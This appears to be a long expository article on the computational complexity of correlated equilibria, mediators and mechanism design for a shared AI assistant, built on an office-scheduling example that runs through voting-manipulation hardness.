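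The coarse version matters because people can learn it. A player's regret is the difference between what the best fixed choice would have earned and what the player earned. If all players in a repeated one-shot game use methods that drive their average regret to zero, their joint record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often credit such methods with reaching full correlated equilibria, which requires a stronger form of learning.

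### The same advice whenever a state recurs

Correlation helps less in games that last for many weeks. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that in turn-taking games it is PPAD-hard to compute stationary coarse correlated equilibria, in which the assistant uses the same lottery whenever a state recurs. Only one person acts in each state of these games, so there is nothing to correlate and the equilibria amount to Nash equilibria.

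The problem can also be hard without turn-taking. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both players affect the rewards but only one affects the next state. In the office, Ana and Ben would both influence how well this week goes, but only Ana's choices would determine next week's calendar. The players' choices can be truly correlated in these games, yet finding an approximate stationary coarse equilibrium is still PPAD-complete, even when each player has only two actions.

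As with turn-taking, this result holds for a constant error if nobody may gain much by opting out in any state. If that limit applies only on average over the starting states, the result for a constant error depends on the PCP for PPAD conjecture. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) proposed the conjecture in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, and Deng, Li and colleagues cite an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof.

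Stationary advice is hard to compute because it is circular. Ana's actions in a state determine how much the state is worth, which affects her incentives in the states that lead to it, possibly including that state itself. Advice that can depend on the date avoids this problem. The assistant starts with the last week, solves a linear program for each state, and records what each person can expect there. It adds these values to the payoffs for the week before and works backwards. For 1,000 states and ten weeks, it solves 10,000 linear programs. If the game has no last week but the discount factor is 1/2, everything after week ten makes up less than a thousandth of the total value, so the assistant can ignore it.

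Non-stationary coarse correlated equilibria are therefore computable in polynomial time, but to follow one, Ana's and Ben's choices must come from the same random draw, which the assistant can make for them. In the games that Farina and colleagues study, one draw at the start is enough. It selects a complete stationary strategy for each person, and efficient learning methods can find a suitable lottery over such strategies.

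Daskalakis and colleagues also give a method for players who have to learn the game from experience. The number of trial runs is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^{10} S^3 \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states, $A_i$ the number of player $i$'s actions and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. With ten steps, 1,000 states, five actions and an error of 0.1, the formula gives $5 \times 10^{22}$ runs, so the guarantee has no practical use at this size. The theoretical progress is in how the number grows with the size of the group. For ten people with five actions each, the formula contains the number 5 where a method that treated every combination separately would need 9,765,625.

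### Two assistants that learn separately

Suppose that Ana and Ben each have their own assistant, and the two assistants learn from experience without sharing random numbers. In a repeated one-shot game, they could still reach a coarse correlated equilibrium by reducing their regret. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, show that this fails when each round is itself a game with several steps:

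- With two players whose strategies depend only on the current state and step, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep everyone's regret low, assuming P ≠ PPAD.
- With three players, the same is true even if strategies can depend on everything that has happened in the round, assuming that randomized algorithms can't solve all PPAD problems quickly.
- If $m$ players don't know the game, the number of trials they need grows exponentially with $m$. This result needs no conjecture and holds however much computing power they have.

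These limits apply even if a central computer chooses all the strategies, as long as the players act independently within each round. After 1,000 rounds, the record of play is a mixture of only 1,000 combinations of independent strategies. In the games that Foster and colleagues construct, a player who watches the first few moves of a round can work out which combination is in use and respond to it. The players can therefore keep their regret low only if some of the strategies nearly form a Nash equilibrium of a hard-to-solve one-shot game built into the larger one.

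A little coordination is enough to avoid this problem. In a method called V-learning, the players learn independently and use shared random numbers only at the end, to combine what they have learned into a coarse correlated equilibrium. Ana's and Ben's assistants could use such a method while remaining separate systems.

Full correlated equilibria are harder to learn. Reaching them requires low swap regret, meaning that a player couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one strategy with another. In games with many steps and private observations, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that a learner facing an adversary may need exponentially many rounds to make swap regret small, regardless of its computing power. Their result doesn't rule out other ways of computing the equilibrium.

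### Complete plans and timely advice

An assistant can give advice when people need it or hand out complete plans on Monday. Complete plans let people work without further contact, but they reveal more. Suppose that on Wednesday Ana can withdraw her request for the analyst and take a guaranteed 5 points. The lottery is worth 5.25 points on average, so she stays in if she won't hear Friday's advice until Friday. If Monday's plan already included the advice to yield, staying in is worth only 4.67, so she withdraws.

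Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* to show that working backwards fails for complete plans. They repair the method by using only lotteries in which each player expects the same payoff from obeying, whatever advice they receive. The repaired method finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time if everyone sees the state and the number of players is fixed. But in the yield-or-insist game, only the three Nash equilibria meet this restriction, so Ana and Ben would lose all the benefit the lottery had added.

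When players have private observations, researchers usually write the game as a tree of every possible sequence of events. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding an equilibrium in complete plans is no harder than the hardest problems in PPAD. Whether it is easier remains open. With two players, it is PPAD-complete if the number of joint plans in the lottery has a limit that grows roughly with the square of the tree's size.

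Finding the best such equilibrium is much harder. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) proves that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether any such equilibrium reaches a given total value. Cheval and colleagues report that Horn has since strengthened this to EXPTIME-hardness, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on an unproven conjecture. If people hear each piece of advice only when they need it, finding one equilibrium takes polynomial time, but finding the best is still NP-hard.

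### The assistant as a mediator

The NP-hardness disappears if the assistant can also listen and remember. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, add a mediator to the game tree. Whenever Ana has to act, three things happen:

1. She sends the mediator a report of what she has seen, which may be false or empty.
2. The mediator recommends an action, taking into account everything that anyone has reported so far.
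3. She chooses an action, which may differ from the recommended one.

A communication equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. People could use messages in many ways, but any equilibrium outcome they can reach is also possible when everyone reports honestly and follows the mediator's recommendations. To see why, imagine that Ana has a device that takes her honest report, sends the mediator what she would have sent, and turns the reply into the action she would have chosen. A new mediator could perform these steps itself, and Ana would have no more reason to deceive or disobey it than she had to change her original strategy. The designer can therefore assume honesty and obedience, and look only for the best mediator strategy that gives nobody a reason to deviate.

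The larger game would grow exponentially if it recorded everything that everyone might have reported, so Zhang and Sandholm simplify it in two ways. If a person's report contradicts their earlier messages, the mediator treats it as silence. The game also leaves out every history in which more than one person has lied or disobeyed, because an equilibrium only has to prevent people from gaining by deviating alone. The actual events determine what the honest people reported, so the game needs a separate record only for the single deviator. If the original tree has $|\mathcal{H}|$ nodes and $|\Sigma|$ is the total number of personal histories the players can have, the larger game has on the order of $|\mathcal{H}||\Sigma|$ nodes.

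Let $x$ be the mediator's strategy and $y_j$ a way for player $j$ to lie or disobey. The best communication equilibrium solves

$$\max_x\; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{y_j}\; x^\top A_j\, y_j \le 0 \;\text{ for every player } j,$$

where $c^\top x$ is the value of the outcome, for example the total for Ana and Ben, and $x^\top A_j y_j$ is what player $j$ gains by deviating. The inner maximum is itself a linear program, and a standard technique called duality replaces it with linear constraints. The added variables represent the most that player $j$ could still get from each decision point onwards. The result is one linear program of polynomial size.

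Ben can still report that the auditor's deadline is a day earlier than it is. The program's constraints cover this lie and everything he might do after it, and they ensure that he gains nothing by lying. To achieve this, the mediator may have to give early deadlines less weight than it would if Ben always told the truth.

### What memory changes

Zhang and Sandholm show that the usual forms of correlated equilibrium with timely advice correspond to a mediator that, when advising Ana, remembers its conversation with her but not what Ben has told it. This mediator is like two planners who share a goal but can't pool their information, which is the situation that makes team planning NEXP-hard. Finding the best strategy for such a planner in an explicit game tree is NP-hard. A mediator that remembers everything is a single planner, and linear constraints can describe all its strategies compactly.

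In the tiling game, for instance, Ana and Ben had to tile the whole floor in advance because neither knew the other's square. A mediator that knew both squares could choose two suitable tiles for each pair of squares as it came up.

| What the assistant does in a game tree | Finding one equilibrium | Finding the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Hands out complete plans in advance | In PPAD | EXPTIME-hard |
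| Gives advice when needed, remembers only the current person's conversation | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Gives advice when needed, remembers all conversations | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Memory can also improve the outcome. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, each player can expect a payoff of only 1/2 in every coarse correlated equilibrium, but a well-informed mediator can raise that to 3/4. The mediator tells a player the result of a coin toss when both players benefit from a correct guess, and withholds the other player's move when knowing it would tempt her to break the plan.

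An office assistant that keeps each user's conversation separate to protect privacy would resemble the forgetful mediator. An assistant that remembered Ana's rumour about the client could instead use it when advising Ben without repeating it to him, although he might guess some of it from the advice.

### People who can stay silent but not lie

Some reports are hard to fake. Ben might be able to forward the auditor's email or withhold it, but not forge one. Zhang and Sandholm call an equilibrium in this setting a full-certification equilibrium. Since people have fewer ways to deviate, more plans are stable, and the best one is at least as good as when reports can be faked.

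The linear program also shrinks. A person can no longer pretend to have seen something that didn't happen, so the larger game has at most $|\mathcal{H}|BD$ nodes, where $B$ is the largest number of branches at any node and $D$ is the depth of the tree. Its size is almost proportional to the size of the original tree, whereas with lying it can grow almost as the square of that size.

Zhang and Sandholm compared these concepts on small two-player games. In the ridesharing games, players move around a map and serve customers. The negotiation game is a simplified version of the board game Sheriff of Nottingham. Each cell gives the best total payoff and the computing time on four processor cores with 64 GB of memory. "Correlated" means timely advice from a mediator that remembers only its conversation with the current player.

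| Game | Possible endings | Correlated | Mediator, lying possible | Mediator, only silence possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridesharing, first map, 3 steps | 4,356 | 9.367 in 12 min 31 s | 9.592 in 3 min 9 s | 9.622 in 0.16 s |
| Ridesharing, second map, 3 steps | 4,096 | 10.791 in 6 min 35 s | 11.464 in 7 min 43 s | 11.485 in 0.19 s |
| Ridesharing, first map, 4 steps | 229,888 | out of memory | out of memory | 10.500 in 2.34 s |
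| Negotiation, 3 rounds | 2,376 | 10.000 in 0.65 s | 0.820 in 1 min 13 s | 10.000 in 0.46 s |

In the ridesharing games, the possibility of lying hardly lowers the total, but it makes the computation more than a thousand times slower with three steps on the first map. On the second map, the polynomial-time method is slower than the methods for the NP-hard problem.

In the negotiation game, lying destroys most of the value. All communication and Nash equilibria give the same payoffs, so a mediator that relies on unverified reports can't improve the outcome. The correlated equilibrium does better only under the assumption that the advice always fits the player's true situation. Checking documents could therefore help an assistant more than better optimization.

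### The size of the tree

"Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the size of the game tree, which can be exponentially larger than a compact description of the same problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose among five actions per step and the week has 1,000 possible states. The transition table has 25 million entries however long they play. Even without chance events, the tree has 15,625 endings after three steps and about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ after ten. The tiling game on the 1,024-by-1,024 floor has about a trillion branches before any player names a tile.

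The problem is still hard when complexity is measured in the size of the compact description. If everyone has the same reward, the best communication equilibrium is the best plan for a single planner who receives every observation. Finding that plan is PSPACE-complete, so a mediator lowers the worst-case complexity for a team from NEXP to PSPACE.

Unknown goals enlarge the tree further. The assistant can treat them as private information, with an opening chance move that assigns each person a goal. If each person has ten possible goals, Ana and Ben's tree becomes 100 times larger, and the tree for a group of ten becomes $10^{10}$ times larger. The assistant also has to know how likely each combination of goals is.

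*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) studies a mediator that knows the rules and the chance probabilities but not what the players want. The mediator uses some rounds to learn about the players' preferences and others to steer the players towards the best correlated equilibrium with timely advice. Recommendations alone are not enough for this, so the mediator also pays the players according to what it observes.

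## Mechanisms that replace the game with an easier one

A designer can also fix a mechanism, a rule that maps what people report or do to what the assistant does, and choose it so that the problem left over is easy to solve. The simplest mechanism settles in advance how much each person counts. The assistant then maximizes

$$w_A U_A + w_B U_B,$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are Ana's and Ben's utilities and the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ add up to 1. There is now one objective, so an assistant that controls the whole timetable faces only an MDP, or a POMDP if it sees just part of the state. Nobody has to find an equilibrium.

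On Thursday, a full day on the pitch scores $0.6\,w_A$, a full day on the audit scores $0.6\,w_B$, and the half-day plan scores 0.4 whatever the weights are. The half-day plan scores highest as long as both weights are above one third, so the designer doesn't need to set them exactly.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the standard argument for adding utilities in this way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) states it with two assumptions, that the group's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Together they imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it leaves no room for valuing a fair procedure. If the half-day plan were impossible,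 equal weights would make the assistant indifferent between tossing a coin for Thursday and giving it to Ana.

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the idea to an AI model that answers many questions, each with two possible answers. If the model gives the first answer to question $z$ with probability $1/2 + t_z$, each person's expected benefit is linear in the $t_z$, and so is any weighted sum of the benefits. The model that maximizes this sum always gives the answer with the higher weighted total. A limit on how much any one person may lose is a linear constraint, so the designer can add such limits and the problem stays easy. The method assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of known features of the answers.

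Language models don't reliably follow such rules even when somebody else has set the priorities. In one test by Yang and colleagues, users with different levels of authority gave a model instructions, and the model was supposed to put the more senior user's first. Performance dropped substantially when the instructions conflicted.

### When people disagree about the facts

Fixed weights are not enough if people have different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider principals who agree on a policy for a shared assistant before it starts work. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, where each person judges policies by their own beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, adds a practical reason to look for such a policy, because people who can't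 agree on a shared system may get separate ones that compete.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to change the weights as observations come in. If person $i$ gave observation $o$ the probability $P_i(o)$, the new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P_i(o)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)}.$$

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Ana gives rain on Wednesday a probability of 0.9, and Ben gives it 0.3. If it rains, multiplying each person's weight by their probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, so the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. A full day on the pitch then scores 0.45 against 0.4 for the half-day plan, and Ana gets Thursday. If it stays dry, the weights become 0.125 and 0.875, and Ben gets Thursday.

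Neither cares about the weather, but both like this policy, which is in effect a bet on the rain. Before Wednesday, Ana expects $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ and Ben expects $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, while the half-day plan would give each of them 0.4. Critch and Russell use a similar example with a cake of unknown colour, in which betting gives each person an expected utility of 27 and sharing gives 20. They show that no policy with fixed weights can give both people 27. If both people have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

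The problem still has a single planner. The assistant can plan as if a random draw, with probabilities equal to the starting weights, had decided at the outset whose picture of the world is correct. If each person's picture has 1,000 states, the combined POMDP has 2,000 for two people and 10,000 for ten, so the number of states grows only in proportion to the size of the group. But the assistant can't observe the result of the draw, even if it sees everything else, so disagreement about how the world works can turn an MDP into a POMDP.

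Under this policy, a person who predicts badly loses nearly all influence. If Ana and Ben each repeat their forecasts for five days and it rains every day, the ratio of their weights becomes $3^5$ to 1, and Ben has 0.4% of the total. He agreed to this at the start, but he may well want to renegotiate by then, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits depend on people honouring the agreement after the bets are settled. Their theorem also assumes that the two know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ana is confident only because she has seen a forecast that Ben hasn't, they should share their evidence first.

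Both versions of the weighted sum assume that the assistant knows Ana's and Ben's utilities. If it has to ask, they can exaggerate, which makes the problem a game again.

### Honest reports without money

Gibbard's theorem limits what a designer can do about this. Fickinger and colleagues apply its 1978 version to an assistant that learns from demonstrations. They call a mechanism straightforward if every person has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. Apart from a technical condition, every straightforward mechanism is a lottery over mechanisms of two types: those with only two possible outcomes, and those in which a single person chooses from a set of lotteries over outcomes.

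For Thursday, the assistant could toss a coin and let the winner choose. Neither Ana nor Ben would have any reason to lie, but they would be no better off than when both exaggerate, since each could still expect only 0.3.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) measure the loss when AI systems learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs, a common training method. A mechanism is strategyproof if honest reporting is each person's best choice whatever the others do. With $k$ people, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 10% for ten people, no matter how much data it has. Methods that ignore strategic reporting can do even worse. In one existing method, a single person can make the result almost worthless for the group by overstating a preference about something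 that nobody cares about.

These are also worst cases, and some restricted problems avoid them. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much each person values each feature of the output, then taking the median for each feature. Suppose three people's values for brevity are −1, 0.5 and 2. The median and the average are both 0.5. If the third person claims 20, the average rises to 6.5 but the median stays at 0.5. The method is approximately strategyproof, and it approaches the best policy as people and data accumulate, if the data cover the possible policies well and the system can adjust each feature independently. A timetable doesn't meet the last condition, because adding an hour for the pitch takes an hour from the audit.

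Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a separate vote on each of their two-answer questions works. Gibbard's theorem allows a majority vote between two outcomes, and if people's benefits simply add up across questions, a person can't gain on one question by lying about another. But the votes don't record how strongly people feel. If two colleagues each gain 0.1 from an answer and a third loses 0.5, that answer wins two to one even though it lowers total value by 0.3.

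### Making demonstrations count

Fickinger and colleagues propose a different way round Gibbard's theorem, which they call a collegial mechanism. It relies on the fact that people's demonstrations are often real work with consequences of its own. If Ana demonstrates a plan she doesn't like, she has to live with the result. As before, she cares about both her own demonstration and the assistant's plan, and $\beta$ is the weight on the demonstration when the plan has weight 1. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, a dishonest demonstration that lowers her own reward lowers it by at least 1, so it costs her at least $\beta$. She can't gain more than $M$ from the assistant's plan. So if $\beta > M$, honesty is her best strategy whatever the others do and whatever rule the assistant uses. (When plans have several steps, the argument needs $M$ to be a limit on the reward from a whole plan.)

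For other rewards, the condition is $\beta > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between a person's best and next-best reward. Ana's values for Thursday are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so $M$ is 0.6, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and $\beta$ must be above 3. The condition would hold if one demonstration set the pattern of her work for four days and the assistant then planned the fifth.

A smaller personal stake also helps. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third colleague, Cara, vote on Thursday's plan, with ties broken at random. Ben votes for the audit and Cara for the half-day plan. If Ana votes for the pitch, there is a three-way tie and her expected utility is 0.33. If she switches to the half-day plan, it wins and she gets 0.4. If her vote also determines how she spends a day of her own, with $\beta = 1$, she still gains 0.07 from the group's decision by switching but loses 0.2 on her own day, so she votes honestly.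 Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, with three voters and three options, a voter's best choice depends on the other votes for one third of all possible utilities when there is no personal stake, and for one ninth when $\beta = 1$.

The guarantee is strongest when the assistant contributes least, because an assistant that does most of Ana's work also removes most of her reason to be honest. In a simulated grid world where one of two people behaved strategically, that person had an incentive to be honest only when $\beta$ was above about 100.

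Honest demonstrations still reveal only people's favourites. To learn more, Fickinger and colleagues let people take turns choosing, and the assistant carries out a person's choice only the first time that person makes it. People prefer rewards sooner, so they choose options in order of preference. The earlier someone chooses an option, the more that choice adds to the option's score. The assistant then picks an option either uniformly at random or with probability proportional to its score. With $m$ options, the best total value is at most on the order of $\sqrt{m\log m}$ times the expected total value of the assistant's pick. For 100 options, that factor is about 21 if the unknown constant is 1, which is a weak guarantee for an office.

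### Charging people for their influence

Payments offer another way to make honesty worthwhile. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, picks the plan $x^*$ with the highest reported total and charges person $i$

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x^*),$$

where $v_j(x)$ is the value person $j$ reports for plan $x$. Buchfuhrer (2011), in *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects*, describes this as the loss that a person's participation causes the others. After paying, each person is left with the total value of the chosen plan minus an amount that their own report can't affect. They therefore want the assistant to maximize the true total, and it can do that only if they tell the truth.

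Without Ana, the assistant would give Ben all of Thursday, worth 0.6 to him. With her, he gets 0.4, so she pays the difference, 0.2. Ben also pays 0.2, by the same reasoning. If Ana puts her whole point on the pitch, she gets the full day but pays 0.6 for it, which leaves her with nothing.

The assistant chooses the right plan, but Ana and Ben each end up with 0.2 after paying. If the money leaves the office, this is worse than the 0.3 they each got when there were no payments and both exaggerated. The mechanism also assumes that people value money in the same way, and colleagues may not want to pay for timetable slots. But *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that without payments, groups that jointly fine-tune a language model to maximize their total welfare have an incentive to misreport their preferences in most circumstances.

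Payments can't support every idea of fairness either. According to Roberts' theorem, if there are at least three outcomes and people may have any preferences, only affine maximizers have payments that make honesty optimal. These rules maximize a weighted sum of utilities plus fixed bonuses for particular outcomes. So in general, a designer who wants to maximize the smallest utility can't use payments to make honesty optimal.

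VCG can be extended to plans with many steps. In *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma et al., 2024), each person reports a complete reward function once, and the mechanism then controls an MDP. To set the payments, it solves the problem once for the whole group and once without each member, so a group of ten requires 11 solutions. Bergemann and Välimäki's dynamic pivot mechanism applies the same principle to people who keep learning new things and report them over time. All these methods need an optimal policy, which is feasible to compute in an MDP of moderate size, but in a POMDP the assistant must solve a PSPACE-complete problem for every payment.

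### Letting a computer design the rule

VCG uses the same rule in all situations. In automated mechanism design, which Conitzer and Sandholm introduced, a computer searches for the best rule for a particular situation, with or without payments.

Suppose only Ben knows whether the auditor's deadline is early or late, and both are equally likely. Ana's and Ben's values for Thursday are as follows:

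| Plan for Thursday | Ben, early deadline | Ben, late deadline | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| All day on the audit | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half a day on each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All day on the pitch | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The audit has the highest total, 1.0, when the deadline is early, and the half-day plan has the highest, 0.8, when it is late. An assistant that knew the deadline could achieve 0.9 on average. But if it asks Ben, he will always say that the deadline is early, because he prefers the full day either way. He ranks the three plans in the same order in both cases, so no rule without a lottery can get him to reveal which case he is in. The best such rule is to spend every Thursday on the audit, which gives an average of 0.75.

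A lottery does better, raising the average total to 0.86. If Ben reports a late deadline, he gets the half-day plan. If he reports an early one, the assistant gives him the full day with probability 0.8 and otherwise spends the day on the pitch. When his deadline is late, claiming it is early is then worth $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ to him, no more than telling the truth.

The designer can find this rule with a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of choosing each of the three plans after each report. The condition that Ben can't gain by lying is linear in these probabilities, much like the obedience constraints for a mediator. If the designer forbids lotteries, every probability must be 0 or 1, and finding the best rule becomes NP-hard in general, even with one decision and one person reporting.

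Under the lottery, when Ben honestly reports an early deadline, the assistant still works on the pitch one time in five, although everyone can see that this is the worse choice. If the assistant dropped the pitch in those cases, Ben would have a reason to lie again. The lottery also depends on the designer's estimates of Ben's values and of how likely each deadline is.

*Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) extends the linear program to repeated interactions, in which one person reports the state at every step and the mechanism chooses the actions. The best rule may depend on everything that has happened so far. With ten possible states and five actions, there are 125,000 histories of states and actions after three steps and about $10^{17}$ after ten. For a fixed number of steps, solving the program takes polynomial time. If the number of steps can grow, guaranteeing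 more than 7/8 of the best achievable value is NP-hard.

Restricting the mechanism to rules that use only the date and the current report doesn't help. Such rules are good enough in an ordinary MDP, but with strategic reporting they can be arbitrarily worse than rules with memory, and the best of them is just as hard to approximate. Planning becomes easier if the reporting person cares only about the current step, as a series of temporary workers might. The best rule then needs only the date, the current report, and the previous state and action, and the time to compute it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

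Zhang and Conitzer's results cover a single reporting person. Zhang and Conitzer cite an earlier linear program for selling one item at a time to several buyers with independent valuations, but its size is polynomial only if the numbers of buyers and steps are both fixed. A group is harder to handle because the rule must specify what happens after every combination of reports. Ten people with ten possible reports each can produce $10^{10}$ combinations in one step.

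### When honesty and speed conflict

VCG gives people no reason to lie but may require too much computation, while fast approximate methods may reward lying. Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008) proved in *On the hardness of being truthful* that a mechanism that is both truthful and fast can lose far more welfare than one that only has to be truthful or only has to be fast.

One example is the combinatorial public project problem, in which a group must choose exactly $k$ of $m$ shared projects to maximize its total value. An office might choose five of 100 training courses. In the main version, extra projects have diminishing returns. If people are honest, a fast method that keeps adding whichever project raises the total most guarantees about 63% of the best total. If computing time doesn't matter, VCG achieves 100% and makes honesty optimal. But no fast deterministic mechanism that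 makes honesty optimal can guarantee much more than a share of $1/\sqrt{m}$, even with payments. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10% for 100 projects and 1% for 10,000.

The proof depends on how VCG behaves when the assistant can't find the best plan. If the assistant uses a fast but imperfect method, Ana may gain by lying because her lie leads the method to a plan it would otherwise have missed. Honesty remains optimal if the assistant always finds the best plan on a fixed list, such as 20 standard timetables. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) explains that, for public projects, Papadimitriou and colleagues first show that all truthful algorithms are based on VCG in this way. For some problems, a short list contains no good plan. If the list is very long, the Sauer–Shelah lemma from combinatorics implies that it contains every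 possible selection from some sizeable subset of the projects, and finding the best entry becomes intractable.

Whether randomized mechanisms can avoid this limit depends on small details of the problem. *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (2011) gives a fast mechanism that recovers the 63% guarantee for coverage valuations, in which each project covers certain needs and a person counts the needs covered. Honesty maximizes each person's average result, though not necessarily their result for every coin toss. The mechanism must also be allowed to choose fewer than $k$ projects. If it must choose exactly $k$, *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) shows that, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no fast mechanism of this kind can guarantee any fixed share of the best total.

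| Requirements for choosing projects | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| Honesty is optimal, with unlimited computing time | 100% |
| Fast, assuming that people are honest | about 63% |
| Fast, honesty is optimal, no lotteries, exactly $k$ projects | about $1/\sqrt{m}$ at most |
| Fast, honesty is optimal on average, up to $k$ projects, coverage valuations | about 63% |
| Fast, honesty is optimal on average, exactly $k$ projects, coverage valuations | no fixed share |

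Small groups with short lists of options don't face this conflict. There are 120 ways to choose three of ten projects and about 75 million ways to choose five of 100, so a computer can compare them all and use VCG exactly. There are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 of 100, too many to compare one by one.

Checking some of the reports is another option, and it doesn't require payments. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) gives fast randomized mechanisms that verify on the order of $k\log m$ people's reports. Choosing five of 100 projects would mean checking about 23 people's reports if the constant is 1, however large the group is. The best possible total may still exceed the total these mechanisms achieve by a factor on the order of $k$ or $\sqrt{m}$, whichever is smaller, so verification doesn't restore the 63% guarantee.

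A designer can instead stop requiring honesty and look for rules with good equilibria. Lucier, Singer and colleagues (2016), in *Equilibrium in Combinatorial Public Projects*, study a simple auction in which people bid on each project, the projects with the highest total bids win, and everybody pays their own bids on the winners. Suppose ten people are choosing one project. Nine of them value project A at 9 and project B at 1, and the tenth values only project C, at 9. Project A is worth 81 in total. But in one equilibrium, the nine each bid 1 on B and nothing on A, the tenth bids 9 on C, and B wins the tie with a total value of 9. None of the nine can make A win on their own without bidding everything it is worth to them.

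This failure disappears if people bid one after another and see the earlier bids. Lucier and colleagues prove that sequential bidding leads to the best total when each person cares only about their favourite among the chosen projects and correctly anticipates how later bidders will respond. The assistant only has to add up the bids, but Ana and Ben now have to do the difficult reasoning.

The theorem on truthful mechanisms relies on a similar assumption about what people can compute. *Limitations of randomized mechanisms for combinatorial auctions* (2011) explains that the $\sqrt{m}$ barrier for coverage valuations already appears with a single person. With nobody to compete with, she would lie only to correct the mechanism's mistakes, which requires finding a better set of projects than the mechanism can. Buchfuhrer argues that some of the hardness results arise because they limit the mechanism's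 computing power but not the person's. When Buchfuhrer lets the mechanism use some of the participants' computing power, VCG-based rules do provably better on some problems, but others remain just as hard.

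## Whether hardness protects the assistant from manipulation

Limited computing power might also help a designer. Gibbard's theorem implies that Ana can sometimes gain by lying, but she still has to work out which lie to tell. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested using voting rules that are easy to apply but make a useful lie too hard to compute.

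### Voting rules that resist a liar

Many familiar rules fail this test. One is the Borda count. With four options, it gives 3 points to a voter's first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. Suppose Ana, Cara and Dan are choosing a day for a workshop, and Ana wants Monday.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
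| Ana, honest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total if Ana is honest** | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana, strategic | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total if Ana is strategic** | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

If Ana knows the other votes, she can find the strategic ranking with a simple procedure. She puts Monday first, then fills each lower place with any day that wouldn't beat Monday from there. Tuesday would win from second place and tie from third, so she puts it last. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this procedure runs in polynomial time and finds a winning ranking whenever one exists. It also works for plurality voting, Copeland's rule (which scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus losses) and maximin (which picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is best).

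The procedure fails for second-order Copeland, a rule chess federations have used to break ties, and finding a profitable lie under this rule is NP-complete. Among options with equal Copeland scores, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving one option up or down Ana's ranking can therefore change the scores of several others. In the proof, the other votes leave many pairs of options exactly tied, and Ana's ranking decides each pair. These pairs represent true-or-false variables in a logic problem similar to 3-SAT. Each main rival of her favourite represents a condition on three variables, and it falls behind only if she settles at least one of its three pairs the right way. She has to satisfy all the conditions at once, and 30 pairs allow about a billion combinations.

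Bartholdi and Orlin later proved that single transferable vote (STV) is also NP-hard to manipulate. STV repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, until one option has a majority. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) reports that only one other natural rule, ranked pairs, was known at the time to be this hard for a single liar. Under maximin and most versions of Copeland's rule, manipulation is easy for one liar but NP-hard for two working together.

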